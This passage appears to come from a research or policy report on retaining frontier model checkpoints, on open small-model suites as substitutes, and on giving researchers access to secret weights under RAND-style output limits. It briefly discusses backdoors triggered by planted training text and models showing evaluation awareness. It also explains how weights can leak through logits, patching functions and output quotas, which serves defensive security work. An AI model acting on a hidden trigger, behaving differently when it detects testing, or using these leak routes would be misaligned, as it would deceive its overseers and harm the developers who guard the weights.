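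Exact reruns are possible if the developer prepares for them. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model from Gensyn, which designed its training software to give bit-for-bit identical results on different kinds of hardware. The software also records a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's state, at every step, so anyone who repeats a step can check the result. Even without the hashes, the software trains about five times more slowly than ordinary code. At the original run's pace, repeating 1,000 steps would occupy its 48 GPUs for nearly eight hours, compared with about 70 minutes for ordinary code. That is manageable for one segment, but few companies would accept a fivefold slowdown of an entire frontier run.

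Exact repetition on the same hardware may add much less overhead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese developer's report on its own large models, claims deterministic training code with "minimal performance overhead". But a recipe for repeating a training run gets less useful with age. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that exact repetition generally isn't guaranteed across generations of chips or versions of the software, so the developer might have to keep old machines running as well.

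If a training run can be repeated exactly, a developer can decide which checkpoints to keep after the run is over. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes experiments that saved no weights on the first pass, only measurements and a hash every 100 steps. The researchers then chose steps by a fixed rule, retrained each model from its seed, and saved it at those steps. If a hash didn't match, the rerun stopped. For a frontier model, rerunning would make sense only within a segment that starts from a stored checkpoint.

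### Questions nobody thought of in time

The best argument for keeping weights is that nobody can list in advance the questions that will matter, as crosscoders showed. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applies a measure inspired by a theory of consciousness to 19 checkpoints of three-year-old Pythia models, and finds a sharp shift between steps 128 and 256 in one model. No developer in 2023 would have thought to record that measure. The theory may turn out to be of little use for language models, but developers would also not have thought to record a measure that turned out to be important.

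The argument is more serious for safety. Donaghy and colleagues point out that some biases are difficult or impossible to detect until somebody examines the particular subject, and that a few pieces of training text can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a certain input triggers. Suppose a developer finds, six months after release, that its model writes insecure code whenever a request mentions a particular city. None of its saved scores, answers or activations come from a request like that. To learn when the behavior began, the developer has to run old checkpoints on new requests.

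Suppose the developer trained the model for 100,000 steps on 10 trillion tokens and kept a checkpoint every 5,000 steps. The developer would first test the stage checkpoints. If the behavior was already present at the end of pretraining, up to five more tests would narrow its start to a single gap of 500 billion tokens between checkpoints. If the developer had also kept the data order, it could search that text for the city, remove anything suspicious, and retrain from the checkpoint before the gap. It would need a second rerun with the text left in, because the behavior might disappear by chance. Together, the two reruns would use about a tenth as much compute as pretraining.

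In this example, the developer might do just as well by searching all the training text for the city's name, without any old checkpoints. Dating the behavior is much more useful when there is no obvious word to search for, such as when the model slightly favors one company's products. It is less useful if the text responsible was spread evenly through training, since the behavior may then have grown too gradually to have a clear starting point.

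The possibility of unforeseen questions is therefore a good reason to keep more than scores, but a much weaker reason to keep more than a sparse set of weights. A developer could reasonably keep every stage checkpoint, checkpoints at doubling step counts early in pretraining, and perhaps 20 evenly spaced checkpoints after that, a few of them with optimizer state. Most of the studies above could have used a set like this, and rerunning parts of training could recover some of the missing checkpoints. If the developer kept them all in a single well-protected store, the extra checkpoints would add little to the risk of theft.

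The time limit is harder to set. Two years from the end of training would have been long enough for the circuit study of Pythia in 2024, but not for the readout swaps of 2026. A hidden behavior can also come to light at any time while the model is still in use, so it would make more sense to start the limit when the developer withdraws the model and any later models built on it. By then, the checkpoints will usually also be less attractive to thieves.

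## Whether open small-model suites can replace frontier checkpoints

Most of what researchers know about how models change during pretraining comes from small models whose checkpoints anyone can download. A security team might therefore ask why a developer should keep a frontier model's intermediate checkpoints. If open suites such as Pythia and its successors can answer the researchers' questions, the developer could delete its own checkpoints once it no longer needed them for crash recovery, instead of guarding them.

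For any given finding, this substitution argument needs four premises:

- The phenomenon also occurs in small models.
- Small models produce it by the same mechanism as large ones.
- Researchers can work out from small models when it would appear in a large one.
- The open models' training resembles the frontier model's training in the ways that matter.

These premises are well supported for simple abilities that appear early in training, but much less so for abilities that appear late, behavior that comes from post-training, and anything small models can't do at all.

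### The open suites and the gap in compute

Researchers have better open models to choose from than they did when Pythia came out in 2023. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two models from a project that the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL lead with CSCS, a supercomputing center. The team trained the first version on 15 trillion tokens of text. It then continued training the smaller model on about 4 trillion more tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion, adding images and audio.

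In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) released Parc, a suite of 18 small models for comparing architectures, with six models for each of three architectures. For each random seed, models of all three architectures were trained on the same text in the same order, so any difference between them very probably comes from the architecture.

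| Suite | Parameters | Tokens before post-training | Checkpoints | Stages covered | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion, in eight sizes | 0.3 trillion | 154 per model | Pretraining | Public, with the exact order |
| Parc | 130 to 169 million | 0.002 trillion | 73 per model | Start of pretraining | Public |
| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | About 6 trillion | All intermediate and stage checkpoints | Pretraining to reinforcement learning | Public |
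| Apertus 1.5 | 8 and 70 billion | 19 and 17 trillion | Major intermediate checkpoints, and stage checkpoints | Pretraining to preference tuning | Public |

Other projects fill some of the gaps. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. This design is common for very large models. The developers released a checkpoint from every major stage, along with the data mixtures and code. Ettinger and colleagues also count Stanford's Marin and LLM360's 70-billion-parameter K2-V2 among the fully open models.

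No suite in the table combines Pythia's range of sizes with post-training. OLMo 3 and Apertus come in two sizes each, so a researcher studying how the effect of reinforcement learning changes with model size can compare only two sizes within each suite.

Researchers have occasionally studied the training of larger models with the developers' help. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) used intermediate checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, with up to 175 billion parameters, obtained from the people who trained them.

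Frontier models are larger than most of these and train on more text, so it is better to compare the computing power that went into each. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, use a standard approximation:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *C* is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

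Training the larger OLMo 3 model took an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 32 billion parameters × 5.7 trillion tokens). The research organization Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Model | Training compute, by the formula | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10²² FLOP | 23,000 |
| OPT, 175 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1,600 |
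| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 460 |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 70 |

The OLMo 3 figure agrees with the hardware use Ettinger and colleagues report. The main part of pretraining ran for 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. The formula implies that each chip averaged about 300 trillion operations per second, or 30 percent of its theoretical peak, which is plausible for a large run. The formula leaves out post-training, which took about nine of the project's 56 days.

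Ettinger and colleagues estimate that those 56 days cost $2.75 million, at $2 per chip per hour. At the same speed and price, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch estimates for Grok 4 would cost over $900 million, so no university is likely to train a model at that scale. Epoch's figure is an outsider's estimate, but even if the true number were half as large, Grok 4 would have used more than 200 times as much compute as OLMo 3. Grok 4 is also over a year old, and newer frontier models may have used more.

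Because of this gap, the substitution argument relies on a long extrapolation, though it could still be correct. Pythia's largest model used about 170 times as much compute as its smallest. Applying a trend from Pythia to Grok 4 requires assuming that the trend continues over a further factor of 23,000 in compute.

### What small and large models have in common

Models of very different sizes seem to go through similar phases early in training. Michaelov and colleagues measured the probabilities that 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters assigned to particular words in ordinary sentences. Early on, the models' predictions mostly followed how common each word was. Later they followed how often a word came after the preceding word, then after the preceding two words, and so on. By step 80 of 4,000, the correlations between the predictions of Parc's three architectures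 were at least 0.93, and they stayed that high.

Three simple quantities accounted for up to 98 percent of the variation in these predictions: how common the word was, how often it followed the preceding words, and how close its meaning was to the rest of the sentence. But this result is about average predictions of ordinary words, and the behavior that worries safety researchers could easily depend on the variation these quantities don't explain.

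Models also learn tasks in a fairly consistent order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests models on 91 tasks, ranging from copying a word to translating one and spelling the result backward. For each model, it records the first checkpoint that got more than 80 percent of a task's answers right, then compares the orders using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average across 45 pairs of models was 0.81. Models learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late. In 54 of 76 comparisons, a task that combined simpler ones was learned no earlier than its components.

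The correlations for individual pairs are less encouraging for anyone who wants to extrapolate to much larger models.

| Pair of models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion, and OLMo 3, 7 billion | 0.93 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion, and Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.92 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion, and OLMo 2, 13 billion | 0.72 |
| Pythia, 410 million, and OLMo 2, 13 billion | 0.64 |

The smallest OLMo 2 model learned tasks in nearly the same order as a Pythia model of similar size, but in a noticeably different order from a larger OLMo 2 model. The pair of models with the largest size difference had the lowest correlation. Some of this decline may be an artifact, because the comparison treats all the tasks a model never learns as tied for last, and small models probably have more of them. Still, the agreement seems to weaken as the size gap grows, and a frontier model may be many times larger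 than the largest model compared.

The agreement also depends on using the same accuracy threshold for every model. When the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. A weak model can reach half of its best score early while still being bad at the task.

### The same mechanism, up to a point

Tigges and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that models of different sizes solve a task in the same way. They found that Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters use the same types of attention head and similar overall methods. They conclude that studies of small models' circuits can be informative about larger ones.

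The study used tasks that even small models could learn, and all but the weakest model performed about equally well in the end. This made the comparison possible, but it also means the study could not show what large models do differently on tasks too hard for small ones. Larger models also had circuits with more components.

Copy suppression heads, which lower the probability of a word that has already occurred, had opposite effects in two families of models. In the GPT-2 model where researchers first worked out how a model completes the sentence about John and Mary, these heads made the right name less likely. In Pythia, they made it more likely, because they mostly suppressed the wrong name. A researcher who assumed the heads had the same effect in both would have been wrong about whether removing them helps or hurts.

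A small model may also finish training in a state that a large model only passes through. Xia and colleagues looked for text that a small model finds more plausible than a large one does. They generated it one token at a time, choosing each token *x* with a probability proportional to

max(0, *p*ₛ(*x*) − *p*ₗ(*x*))

where *p*ₛ comes from the 125-million-parameter OPT model and *p*ₗ from the 30-billion-parameter one. The result was grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great".

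"Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales" measured the probability that OPT checkpoints of several sizes assigned to grammatical text containing hallucinations. The smallest model assigned this text a higher probability as training went on. The 1.3-billion-parameter model did too at first, but it and the larger models later assigned the text a lower probability. Anyone who studied only the smallest model would have concluded that training makes a model favor such text, which is the opposite of what happens in large models.

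Armeni and colleagues found a similar pattern in their word-list study. When Pythia models first learned to repeat a list of nouns, they did better with concrete nouns like "whisky" than with abstract ones like "respite". By the end of training, this difference had nearly vanished in all but the two smallest models, which have 14 million and 31 million parameters.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

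Even if large and small models acquire an ability in the same way, researchers need a rule for predicting when a large model will acquire it. Tigges and colleagues found that abilities tend to appear after a similar number of training tokens whatever the model's size, and Armeni and colleagues' results are mostly consistent with this. In the latter study, however, the two smallest models needed about five times as many tokens as the others before their performance on the noun lists leveled off, and they never did as well.

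Xia and colleagues propose a different rule, based on perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. On 74 multiple-choice tasks, OPT models with the same perplexity did about equally well, regardless of their size or how long they had trained.

The two rules can lead to quite different predictions. In a made-up example, a small model acquires an ability after 100 billion tokens, when its perplexity is 12. A large model would also acquire it at about 100 billion tokens if token count determines the timing, but perhaps after only 20 billion if perplexity does, because large models learn more from the same amount of text. The difference probably matters little at the very start of training, when models of all sizes improve at a similar pace, which could be why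 the token rule works for early abilities. The choice of rule matters much more for late abilities, and some small models never reach the required perplexity.

The token rule also has exceptions. On the sentence about John and Mary, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model. Researchers who tested only models up to 2.8 billion parameters would probably have expected the larger ones to learn at least as quickly.

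Chance also makes predictions harder. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that learned synthetic tasks, such as adding numbers longer than the ones they had trained on. At many sizes, runs that differed only in their random seed either succeeded or did poorly, with few in between. Someone who trained one model of each size could see either a sudden jump in ability or a steady rise, depending on the seeds. If a size has an even chance of success, five runs will all have the same outcome only about 6 percent of the time, so a handful of seeds is usually enough to reveal the variation. Pythia now has nine extra runs for each size up to 410 million parameters, but nobody repeats a frontier model's training that many times.

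### Behavior that small models don't have

Some effects are absent or reversed in small models. In Pythia, the link between a fact's frequency in the training text and the model's accuracy appeared only in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more.

More recently, in a pilot study, Laubrock asked four commercial models to judge whether a person or an AI had written German chat messages and to rate their confidence. The table shows how often each model would rate a random AI message as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover five versions of the prompt.

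| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 to 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.63 to 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69 to 0.90 |

The smallest model consistently ranked the messages the wrong way around, while the larger ones got the direction right. Testing only the small model could easily lead to the wrong conclusion. But this was a pilot on a single set of messages, and the companies don't disclose how they trained these models, so something other than size may explain the difference.

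Small models may lack the most dangerous abilities entirely, leaving researchers nothing to study. If a 7-billion-parameter model can't get far into AISI's simulated network takeover, researchers can't use it to find out when the ability to finish the takeover develops. Propensities are a little easier to study, because weak versions of them sometimes occur in small models. For example, OLMo 3 occasionally remarks on being tested, though most of these remarks are ambiguous.

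Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that there is not yet a practical theory for predicting which abilities will emerge in the most advanced models. They add that large models may learn more from each example, so it is unclear whether dangerous material must be filtered more thoroughly from their training data than from that of small models. If a filter missed 1 percent of the dangerous documents, a small model might show no visible effect while a large model learned the subject from them.

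Casper and colleagues report that filtering has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological risks, but that one implementation was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They suspect that the details of the method matter. A developer that tested its filter only on a small model would risk the filter failing on a larger one.

### Differences in the training recipe

Even a much larger open suite might not help if its training differed too much from a frontier developer's. Ettinger and colleagues compared their 32-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model with the 70-billion-parameter model from the first version of Apertus. By the formula above, Apertus used nearly six times as much compute. On the MATH set of mathematics problems, Apertus scored 36.2 percent and the OLMo model scored 96.2 percent. On a harder set from a 2025 competition, Apertus scored 0.1 percent and the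 OLMo model scored 78.1 percent.

The OLMo model had learned to reason at length before answering, which explains much of the difference. This made it a far better substitute for a frontier model in studies of how such reasoning develops, even though it used less compute. A suite can also become more useful for some questions without getting larger. For example, Apertus 1.5 has an optional reasoning mode that raises the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points.

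Outsiders can't check how closely an open recipe matches a secret one. Xu and colleagues note that the strongest models with public weights are usually released without their data, code or recipes, and that fully open models still perform worse than these models. The uncertainty is greatest for post-training, where developers use different methods, which can have different effects. For example, evaluation awareness seems to have come from different stages in Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and OLMo 3, so Anthropic and OpenAI could not have learned from an open suite which stage to examine.

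Models with public weights but secret training data are a partial remedy. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best of them are only 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and say that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let outsiders do safety research on a nearly frontier-level model. Researchers can study what such a model computes, but they can't study its training unless the developer also released earlier checkpoints.

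### Three kinds of question

Whether a substitute is good enough depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Kind of question | Example | Can open suites replace frontier checkpoints? |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a method | Does this tool detect when a feature forms? | Mostly, with a final check on a large model |
| Finding a general regularity | Do models learn to copy before they learn to translate? | Partly, and less so as the size gap grows |
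| Auditing one model | When did this model start to write insecure code? | No |

Small models are better than frontier models for developing methods. Researchers know what text the small models were trained on, can repeat an experiment cheaply and can train new versions that differ in one respect. He et al. worked mainly with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, then applied their method to a larger Pythia model and to OLMo 2, using 32 checkpoints of each. They took 20 of the 32 Pythia checkpoints from the first 10,000 steps, where they expected the fastest changes. They did not need a security team's approval to download them. The main risk is that a method may become too expensive or stop working on a much larger model, but a developer can check this by testing it on one or two frontier checkpoints.

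Open suites are better suited to finding general regularities than any frontier developer's checkpoints, because they include many sizes, several families and repeated runs. A hundred checkpoints from one frontier run would show what happened in that run, but not how much of it was typical. It is harder to show that a regularity also holds at the frontier. Researchers who claim that one does should make a specific prediction, such as the order in which five abilities will appear, and test it on a frontier model. Ten checkpoints might well be enough to prove the prediction wrong.

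An audit examines one particular set of weights. Evidence from another model helps only to the extent that the two models share the cause of the behavior, and auditors often look for things that other models wouldn't share, such as a mistake in the data, a planted backdoor, or a chance effect of the random seed. Even retraining a model from its original seed can produce a quite different one, so a small model from another developer can't replace the model under audit.

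Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues tested substitution in almost ideal conditions. They wanted to predict which passages the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would memorize, using smaller Pythia models that had read exactly the same text in the same order. If *S* is the set of passages the small model memorized and *L* is the set the large one memorized, the two relevant measures are

precision = |*S* ∩ *L*| / |*S*|

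recall = |*S* ∩ *L*| / |*L*|

The team also tested partly trained checkpoints of the large model itself on passages from the first 16 percent of the training text.

| Used for the prediction | Compute, as a share of the full 12-billion run | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model, 70 million parameters | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Finished model, 1.4 billion | 12% | 55.4% |
| Finished model, 6.9 billion | 58% | 79.5% |
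| The 12-billion model, early checkpoint | 16% | 50.0% |
| The same model, middle checkpoint | 58% | 71.1% |
| The same model, late checkpoint | 86% | 91.6% |

The smallest model missed four-fifths of what the large model memorized, and even the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which is more than half as large, missed a fifth. If the large model had memorized 1,000 people's private details, an auditor using the 6.9-billion-parameter model would have overlooked about 205 of them. However, the large model also memorized 95.6 percent of the passages that the smallest model did. In this case, an auditor could treat a problem found in a small model as a reliable warning about the large one, but could take hardly any reassurance from finding none.

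The model's own earlier checkpoints were no better than smaller finished models, trained with similar amounts of compute, at predicting what the finished model would memorize. To find out what a finished model has memorized, an auditor has to test that model. Only its own intermediate checkpoints can show when it memorized a passage and what data it was training on at the time.

### Small models trained inside the laboratory

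A developer can avoid the problem of different recipes by training small models, or proxies, on its own data with its own methods. Many developers already train small models to make decisions about large ones. Ettinger and colleagues did this for OLMo 3, and found that small models could score no better than chance on some tasks, while differences on others were too small to distinguish from noise. They combined the scores of related tasks, developed substitute measures that work better for small models, and either tested noisy tasks with more examples or dropped them. One substitute measure might be the probability that a model gives to the right answer, which can rise before the model gets any answers right.

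Proxy models can take little compute to train. If the developer reduces parameters and tokens in the same proportion, a model a tenth of the size needs only a hundredth of the compute. Three proxies, at 1/100, 1/30 and 1/10 of the frontier model's size, would together need about 1.1 percent of the compute used for the frontier run, and the developer could train the smallest one several times with different random seeds.

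A proxy trained on a tenth of the text has only a 10 percent chance of being trained on any particular document, such as a single poisoned page, so it might reveal nothing about a behavior that came from that page. Training all three proxies on the full text would raise their cost to about 14 percent of the frontier run's, which is much harder to justify, and the memorization results suggest that they would still miss a great deal.

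A small base model may also be too weak to benefit from a frontier post-training recipe. Reinforcement learning on everyday instructions helped an early OLMo 3 checkpoint far less than a late one. A small proxy could similarly fail to develop a behavior that comes from successful reinforcement learning, because it rarely succeeds at the training tasks.

Theft of a proxy model would be less dangerous than theft of the frontier model, since the thief could probably download something more capable. The developer could therefore let many more of its researchers work on the files directly. But the proxies might reveal more about the company's current training methods than an old frontier checkpoint would, so they would still need protection as trade secrets.

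The best use of proxies is probably to reduce the number of frontier checkpoints researchers need. A developer could save checkpoints often for each proxy and rarely for the frontier model. Its researchers would look for changes in the proxies, predict when the same changes should occur in the frontier model, and test the predictions on its few checkpoints. A failed prediction would be especially interesting to safety researchers, because it might mean that the frontier model had developed something the proxies lacked. If the researchers made these comparisons during the frontier model's training, the developer could still save extra checkpoints around the time of the discrepancy.

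Proxies are also useful after an audit has found a problem. If a frontier model turns out to write insecure code for certain users, the developer can train several small models, each with different suspicious texts removed, and see which removal affects the behavior. This would narrow down the possible causes cheaply, but the developer would still need an earlier checkpoint of the frontier model to confirm which one is responsible.

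## Studying weights without being able to copy them

Researchers who need a frontier model's checkpoints rarely need their own copy. For example, they can test whether an attention head matters to an answer by running the model with and without that head, and the result is a single number. A developer could keep the weights on a machine that few people control, run researchers' experiments there, and send them the results. But a researcher with enough freedom to run useful experiments can often write one that returns the weights.

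### RAND's three permitted interfaces

At SL3, even authorized users cannot read the weights directly. RAND suggests three kinds of permitted interface and lets the security team reject any of them or add others.

One option is to offer only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. The simplest example is a chatbot, which takes in text and returns text. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, RAND proposes a pair of functions for trusted researchers. One takes input vectors and returns the output of the model's final layer, while the other takes gradients for that layer and returns gradients for the inputs. With these, a researcher could train a "soft prompt", a set of input vectors that steers the model, without seeing or changing the weights. Changing the weights would require the developer's software to calculate and apply the updates on its own side.

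Reviewers of functions that researchers submit have to look for indirect leaks. RAND warns that an engineer could easily extract the weights from a service that accepts any loss function and returns the loss. The loss often includes a penalty on large weights, so a loss function may be able to read the model's weights. A dishonest researcher could then submit functions that return the weights one at a time.

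A model's ordinary outputs can reveal some of its weights. RAND would allow a service to return logits, the token scores a model computes by multiplying its final activation by the readout. Someone who collects logits for enough prompts can work out how many numbers that activation contains and recover the readout up to an unknown change of coordinates. RAND cites a 2024 paper by Carlini and colleagues on stealing part of a commercial language model. A cautious security team might have the service return only the chosen tokens instead of logits.

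RAND's second option is an output-limited server. Researchers upload any code and data they like through one connection and receive results through another, which limits how much data can leave. As an example, RAND suggests a limit of 1 percent of the size of the weights per year for all users combined.

The last option is an isolated network, where researchers can run any code and look at unlimited outputs. The computers have no outside connections, and nobody may bring electronic devices into or out of the room. This relies on people being unable to carry much information out in their heads or on paper. RAND considers it promising for the most flexible work, but more expensive and harder to scale. It also warns that hidden devices may become harder to detect.

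RAND would let up to 100 people use output-limited servers and up to 50 use an isolated network, compared with the 20 who may make copies. It sets no limit on how many people can use the certified functions, and the public can use some of them indirectly through products. Nobody's access should be permanent, so researchers would have to renew their permissions periodically.

According to RAND, many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, satisfy none of the three options because they give the user full access to the weights. A typical interpretability library loads the model into the researcher's own program, where a single line of code can print or save any weight. A developer that wanted to reach SL3 would therefore have to replace its researchers' tools as well as move its files.

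### How much an output limit lets out

An output limit is attractive because nobody has to work out what a researcher's code does. A thief could hide weights in the last digits of the numbers behind a chart, but those digits would still count toward the limit. But the protection depends on setting the right limit, and RAND's examples are not all consistent with its own ceiling.

RAND's example server releases at most 400 KB an hour, or 3.5 GB a year. RAND reasons that a person can't read more than about 100 bits per second, which is 45 KB an hour, so the server leaves ample room for text and tables. It leaves very little for raw activations. In a model whose layers are 12,288 numbers wide, one layer's activation for one token takes up

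12,288 × 2 bytes ≈ 25 KB

The server could release about 16 activation vectors an hour, enough to cover one short sentence at one layer. So researchers would have to analyze activations inside the server and take out only summaries.

RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. Together, these accounts could release

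50 × 1 GB × 12 = 600 GB a year

For a 1 TB model, that is 60 percent of the weights, or 60 times RAND's ceiling. RAND would allow 100 people to use output-limited servers, and if each had the same quota, together they could release more than 1 TB in a year. RAND may have had in mind a single dishonest researcher, who would need 83 years to take 1 TB, but a thief who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months.

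A thief could also settle for a 4-bit version of the model, or part of one, so RAND advises developers to leave a large margin by assuming the model is a tenth of its stored size or less. The table applies this to a 1 TB model.

| How the developer counts the model | Size | 1% ceiling | Yearly output of one server at 400 KB an hour | Yearly output of 50 accounts at 1 GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
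| As stored, at 16 bits per weight | 1,000 GB | 10 GB a year | 0.35% of the size | 60% |
| At 4 bits per weight | 250 GB | 2.5 GB | 1.4% | 240% |
| At a tenth of its stored size | 100 GB | 1 GB | 3.5% | 600% |

With the full margin, even the single server exceeds the ceiling. A developer with ten such servers, each with its own limit, would release ten times as much, so one limit has to cover all of them.

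The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work. The strictest ceiling in the table would give 50 researchers 20 MB each per year. That is about 5 million tokens of plain text, which should be plenty for someone who needs only scores, tables and sample answers, but far too little for someone who wants to export activations. RAND notes that developers may need better software to keep researchers from using up their quotas by accident.

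### Setting the limit for an archive

Suppose a developer keeps 154 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model on one server and limits the server's yearly output to 1 percent of everything stored there. Each checkpoint is 2 TB, so the archive takes up 308 TB and the server could release about 3.1 TB a year. A thief could take the finished model in eight months without exceeding the limit, or a 4-bit version in two months.

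The developer should instead calculate the limit from one checkpoint, which gives 20 GB a year, or 2 GB with RAND's margin. The limit should stay the same as the developer adds checkpoints, so that a thief needs just as long to copy the finished model from an archive of 154 checkpoints as from an archive of one.

A server may also hold smaller models that are worth stealing. A limit of 20 GB a year would allow three 4-bit copies of a 12-billion-parameter model to leave. An adapter for a public base model can be smaller still. If it has 0.6 percent as many parameters as the base model, it fits within a limit of 1 percent of the base model's size. The limit should therefore be based on the smallest file worth stealing. RAND acknowledges that output limits may stop being practical if much smaller models acquire dangerous abilities.

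No realistic limit protects secrets that fit on a page, such as a model's architecture or the proportions of its training data. To protect these from its own researchers, a developer would need to have people read the outputs or keep the information off the server.

### Matching research to the interfaces

Most research on checkpoints could happen inside an output-limited server. The certified functions suit work that follows an established procedure.

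| Task | With certified functions | On an output-limited server | What has to stay inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Possible where the developer offers a patching function | Works well | Activations |
| Training a sparse autoencoder | Only with the developer's own training program | Works, given enough computing power | Activations and the trained autoencoder |
| Fine-tuning | Works with approved methods | Works with any method | The new checkpoint |
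| Comparing checkpoints | Works for standard measurements | Works for any measurement | The weights and the differences between them |

In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation from one prompt with the corresponding activation from another and measures how the model's answer changes. Patching every layer of a 96-layer model at each of 20 tokens gives 1,920 results, which take up less than 8 KB at 4 bytes each. Researchers could export about 50 such sets an hour from RAND's example server, so its output limit would restrict this work very little.

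A patching function can leak weights if it lets a researcher insert any vector into a linear layer and read the layer's output. If the vector is 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, the output is one column of the layer's weight table, plus any constant the layer adds. Repeating this for each of 12,288 positions gives a full 12,288 by 12,288 table. A certified function should therefore return only a score, such as the difference between the logits of two possible answers. On the output-limited server, the researcher could still try this method, but exporting one table would take a month, and a trillion-parameter model contains the equivalent of more than 6,000 such tables.

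Training a sparse autoencoder requires far more data. A billion activations of this width take up about 25 TB, many times the size of the model, so the training has to happen where the model is. The finished autoencoder, with 65,536 features, consists mainly of two tables totaling 3.2 GB, which RAND's example server would need 11 months to release. The researcher could instead export the locations of the ten passages that activate each feature most, then look up the passages in their own copy of the text. At 8 bytes per location, the full list takes up about 5 MB, or 13 hours of output. The main loss is that outside colleagues can't check or reuse the autoencoder.

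Fine-tuning produces a new checkpoint, which the developer has to protect like the original. The researcher can question the new model but can't publish it or run it elsewhere. The certified functions also limit the researcher to training methods that the security team has reviewed, which rules out some of the most interesting experiments.

Comparisons between checkpoints usually produce little data, since an accuracy score or RankMe value is one number per checkpoint. But certified functions are poorly suited to new kinds of comparison. Probably no developer would have offered a function for combining one checkpoint's activations with another's readout before He and colleagues did it, whereas researchers on an output-limited server could have written one themselves. Some comparisons would need a lot of memory there, since a crosscoder covering three checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model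 needs activations from three sets of weights of 2 TB each.

All four tasks are possible on an isolated network, where researchers can also look through raw activations without a quota. This is probably most useful early in a project, when they don't yet know which summary to ask for. But they have to travel to the room and work without the internet, remote colleagues or any coding assistant that runs on an outside server.

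### Remote experiments with NNsight and NDIF

Researchers already run experiments on large models that they never download. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) describe a system for this, which they built mainly because large models are expensive and difficult to run. They surveyed 184 papers on model internals. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although much better open models were available.

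NNsight is a free programming library. A researcher writes an experiment as though the model were on their own computer, but the library records the operations instead of carrying them out. It sends this record, called an intervention graph, to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps open models loaded. Northeastern University developed NDIF in partnership with a supercomputing center at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. The service inserts the researcher's operations at the right points in the model's computation, runs the model, and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving.

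In one example, a researcher gives a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three of its neurons to a high value. The researcher gets back the model's next word, which this intervention can change from "truth" to "lie". The researcher's computer needs an outline of the model's architecture, but not the weights.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested NDIF's remote service with activation patching on OPT models of up to 66 billion parameters. Larger models took longer to load on a user's own cluster, while NDIF's models were already loaded. Sending requests over the network added a roughly constant delay, and the remote service was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Early users also tried it with Llama 3.1 405B. *eDIF* (2025) describes a feasibility study of a European counterpart.

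NDIF was also much faster than Petals, an earlier service that sends activations to the researcher's computer and back whenever the researcher wants to change them. NDIF can change the activations and calculate the result on the server, so it only has to send back the result. Researchers who follow an output limit would have to work this way anyway, and the comparison with Petals suggests it could save them time.

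NDIF's models are public, so it doesn't try to hide their weights from users. It lists access to model parameters among NNsight's features. Users work on a copy of the parameters, so one person's changes don't affect another's experiment. But someone who can compute with a copy and save the result can read the weights, so the service would have to change to meet RAND's rules for a secret model.

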